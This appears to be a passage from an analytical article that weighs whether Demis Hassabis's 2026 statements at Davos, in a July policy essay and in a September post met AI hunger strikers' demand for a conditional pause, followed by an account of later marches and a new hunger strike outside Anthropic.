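Hassabis came closest to answering the strikers in January 2026, about four months after Sheremet ended his fast. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg told him that some people had advocated a pause to let regulation and society catch up. She asked whether he would advocate one "in a perfect world" if he knew that every other company and country would pause too, and he replied, "I think so."

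Hassabis added that he had already said publicly what he would like to see. When he started DeepMind, he hoped that researchers would work together as AGI came close. He imagined an international equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the best scientists would take the final steps carefully, with help from philosophers, economists and others. But he said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least "some kind of minimum standards", and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

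Chang's question was close to the strikers' demand but differed in two ways. Her condition was harder to meet, because it required every country to pause as well as every company. She also asked what Hassabis would advocate, while the strikers wanted him to say what DeepMind would do. This second difference is smaller than it looks, because if everyone else had paused, DeepMind's own pause would be the only one left to advocate.

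Hassabis's reply then moved away from a halt. Scientists at the AI version of CERN he wanted would still be building AGI, but together and more slowly. The strikers' demand did not cover what should happen after a halt, so Hassabis could have accepted it and still wanted such a laboratory. But the "minimum standards" he mentioned could require much less than stopping.

On another Davos panel, Hassabis said more mildly that it might be good to have a "slightly slower pace". Amodei agreed, but said an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. In Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Shakeel Hashim concluded that the executives faced a prisoner's dilemma, since each would prefer to slow down but none would do so alone.

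That preference fits both of the games described earlier, which differ in whether a lab would still want to race once its rivals had stopped. Chang asked about that situation, and Hassabis's answer, "I think so", suggests that he would rather join a shared pause than win alone. The answer is weak evidence, though, because such assurances are easy to give insincerely.

Hassabis has also argued that a moratorium could make things worse. If AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, he said, a programmer in a garage might end up with the power of a data centre. The race would then resume among many unknown people instead of a few companies whose leaders know each other. This is a reasonable objection to a long pause that leaves chip-making alone, which the strikers' demand allowed because it set no time limit and did not mention chips. A shorter pause, or one that also restricted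 chips, would largely avoid the problem.

### The July essay

In July 2026 Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier models. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market.

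Hassabis came closest to the strikers' demand when he wrote that, if the situation became serious enough, the arrangement could be tightened, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Semafor reported this as a call for a potential "mandated pause". That is too strong, because Hassabis wrote of a slowdown and did not specify who would decide that it was necessary or whether a company could refuse.

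The proposal supplies some of what the strikers had left out. The body would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models, and its rules could apply to those models whatever their country of origin. It would also give the companies a forum to agree on a starting date, which separate promises would not.

The proposal's weakness is that routine testing comes just before release, so a company could train a powerful model, keep it for its own research and never submit it. The version of the demand that Trazzi gave reporters has the same gap. Hassabis himself wrote that "recursively self-improving systems", meaning AI that helps to build its own successors, would need robust safeguards. Aaron Scher, who favours an international treaty and a halt, doubted that the proposed body could enact, verify or enforce a slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence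 Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, complained that Hassabis had a plan for finding out whether models were dangerous but none for what to do if they were. That is slightly unfair, since the proposal does mention a slowdown, though only in half a sentence.

Hassabis told Axios that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other AI companies on the proposal, and that the company heads agreed with it at a high level. He wanted the proposed body running before the end of the year.

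### A new job and the September post

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up running DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the change formalised a shift away from day-to-day management that had already begun. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of the company, including the development of Gemini.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Hassabis explained the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier." Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to influence what was coming, and also that DeepMind had everything it needed to lead and that he firmly believed it would. About three weeks earlier, he had published an essay about the dangers of the race. The essay and his message to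 staff are compatible if he thinks that DeepMind should race until everyone agrees to slow down, which a conditional pause also allows.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies needed to pace the development of their models. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed early in the afternoon, Eastern time, and Hassabis posted last, at seven in the evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path and that the details needed working through, "but the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment".

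The plan he was endorsing was a limited slowdown, not a conditional pause. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China, because any further delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. At Davos, Hassabis had put the best Chinese companies perhaps six months behind. With a lead of that size, American companies could delay by about six months in total without China's agreement, but would need its agreement to delay longer. The strikers had asked for a halt that would begin only once all the major companies agreed, including those in China, and could last as long as the agreement did.

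David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that they only wanted to win favourable regulation or influence the election. Sinofsky had made much the same point in July.

### The three statements against the demand

The strikers originally asked DeepMind to promise publicly that it would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. The table compares Hassabis's statements with each part of that request.

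| | Davos, January 2026 | Essay, July 2026 | Post, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it public?** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Does it speak for DeepMind?** | Doubtful. He was chief executive but gave his own opinion. | Doubtful. He signed as chief executive but promised nothing on the company's behalf. | Doubtful. He was chair and no longer ran the company. |
| **Does it commit?** | No. He thought he would advocate a pause. | No. He proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown. | No. He approved of a direction. |
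| **Does it cover development?** | Probably, though Chang did not define "pause". | Yes, but as a slowdown. | Yes, but as a slower pace. |
| **On what condition?** | Every other company and country pauses. | A slowdown is "deemed necessary". | He named none. |

None of the statements meets the demand. The Davos answer comes closest, because it is the only one about a pause that depends on what everyone else does. To meet the demand, Hassabis would have had to say that DeepMind *would* pause on that condition.

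Trazzi drew this distinction himself in 2026, when he objected that Anthropic had said only what it "expects" to do. By that standard Hassabis offered even less, because he described what he would probably recommend, whereas Anthropic was predicting its own conduct. If DeepMind carried on after all its rivals had stopped, he could truthfully say that he had advocated a pause and Alphabet had overruled him.

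That possibility existed even while he was chief executive, because DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. It has been more obvious since August, because Kavukcuoglu now runs the company and reports to Pichai. A campaigner who wanted the September 2025 promise today would need to get it from one of them, and Pichai's message to staff suggests that this would be difficult.

Stop the AI Race is more generous and says that Hassabis took the first step. There is a good case for this, because the head of a major AI company had said publicly that he would probably support a pause if everyone else joined in. That makes it harder for his rivals to dismiss the idea as something only protesters want. Trazzi's theory of change also required one leader to make such a statement first so that others could follow.

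In Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, Robert Wright noted that AI safety advocates had applauded Hassabis online, but called his answer "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon. In the same article, Wright still chose Hassabis over Amodei and Altman as the executive he would most trust with the planet's future, largely because Hassabis had long wanted international cooperation on AI.

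Wright is right that Hassabis gave up almost nothing with his answer, but he would also have given up almost nothing by making the promise the strikers requested. One of their defenders had recommended the demand for that reason. If giving up so little makes the Davos answer worthless, it counts against the original demand too. A firm promise would still have been worth more, because DeepMind's employees and the public could have held the company to it if the condition were ever met.

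DeepMind's behaviour cannot yet show whether it sincerely wants a conditional pause. Hassabis told Chang that people should judge AI companies by their actions, but a company that wants such a pause and one that is only pretending to would both keep building models while their rivals do. A better sign is whether its leaders try to bring about the condition for pausing. Hassabis's months of lobbying for a standards body count in his favour, although he was mainly lobbying for tests.

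### Whether the strike influenced him

There is no direct evidence that the strike prompted Chang's question or Hassabis's answer, though the order of events is suggestive. The strikers asked for a conditional pause in September 2025, Trazzi released his documentary about them on 8 January 2026, and later that month Chang asked Hassabis about a pause in similar terms. She attributed the idea to "some folks", which could mean the strikers, the signatories of the 2023 open letter or others. Neither Chang nor Hassabis mentioned the hunger strike in the exchange.

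Long before the strike, Hassabis had talked about pausing when AI reached a "gray zone" shortly before AGI, although one commentator was unsure whether he meant that DeepMind should stop by itself. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reported his concerns about the race that February, seven months before the strike. His remark at Davos that he was already on record fits this history. However, the old hope he described there was for scientific collaboration, and he did not claim to have made the promise the strikers demanded before.

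If the strike had any effect, it was more likely to have influenced Chang's question than Hassabis's answer. During the fast, Samin had conceded that a reply from one chief executive might lead a journalist to question another. Even without a reply, the strikers could have had a similar effect by making reporters more familiar with the idea of a pause that depended on everyone else pausing too. Still, Chang could easily have thought of the question without them. Executives usually object to a pause by saying that their competitors would carry on, so an interviewer who wants to get past that objection has to ask what they would do if their competitors stopped.

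The later statements had more obvious causes. In July, Hassabis told Axios that the US government's treatment of Anthropic the month before had been "a bit of a wake-up call". An export-control order had frozen the company's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules. He also described the cyber risks of current AI as "warning shots". In September he was responding to Amodei's essay, which two other rivals had already endorsed that day.

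### The marches and a new hunger strike

Stop the AI Race took the demand to San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, and marched there on 21 March and 11 July 2026. Published crowd counts differ, so it is hard to tell from them whether support grew between the two marches. In September protesters marched on City Hall.

The move from London made sense if Hassabis had already taken the first step, because the campaign then needed answers from his rivals. The campaign also switched from fasting to marching, which is much less demanding for each person and lets far more people take part.

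Hunger strikes also continued. Elliot Callender, 22, fasted outside Anthropic to oppose recursive self-improvement (RSI). A photograph published by Pho shows a protester there with a sign that expands the initials differently, telling the company to stop doing "really stupid idea". *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists other demands from Callender, including that Anthropic stop training and developing AI and put at least 80% of its "cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty".

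Reports disagree about when he began. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) and Ferreira's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (2026), both dated 27 November, put him on his third day, while Davis had him entering his fifth that day. Davis is probably right, because Callender's daily updates began on 23 November. That start date also fits Pho's report that 2 December, when he was still fasting, was the tenth day.

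Callender's demand that Anthropic stop does not depend on what its rivals do, which puts him closer to Reichstadter than to Trazzi. He was also more open about using the fast as pressure. Ferreira quotes him as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go more than 40 days, and reports that he might target OpenAI next. There is no established link between his strike and the one in London.

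Callender gave Anthropic an easier option than meeting his largest demands. According to TechSpot, he listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them were met. TechSpot's headline mentions a demand for a warning that "AI might kill everyone". Anthropic could publish that warning without waiting for a rival or a government, and Amodei had already written in September that, without pacing, rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet.
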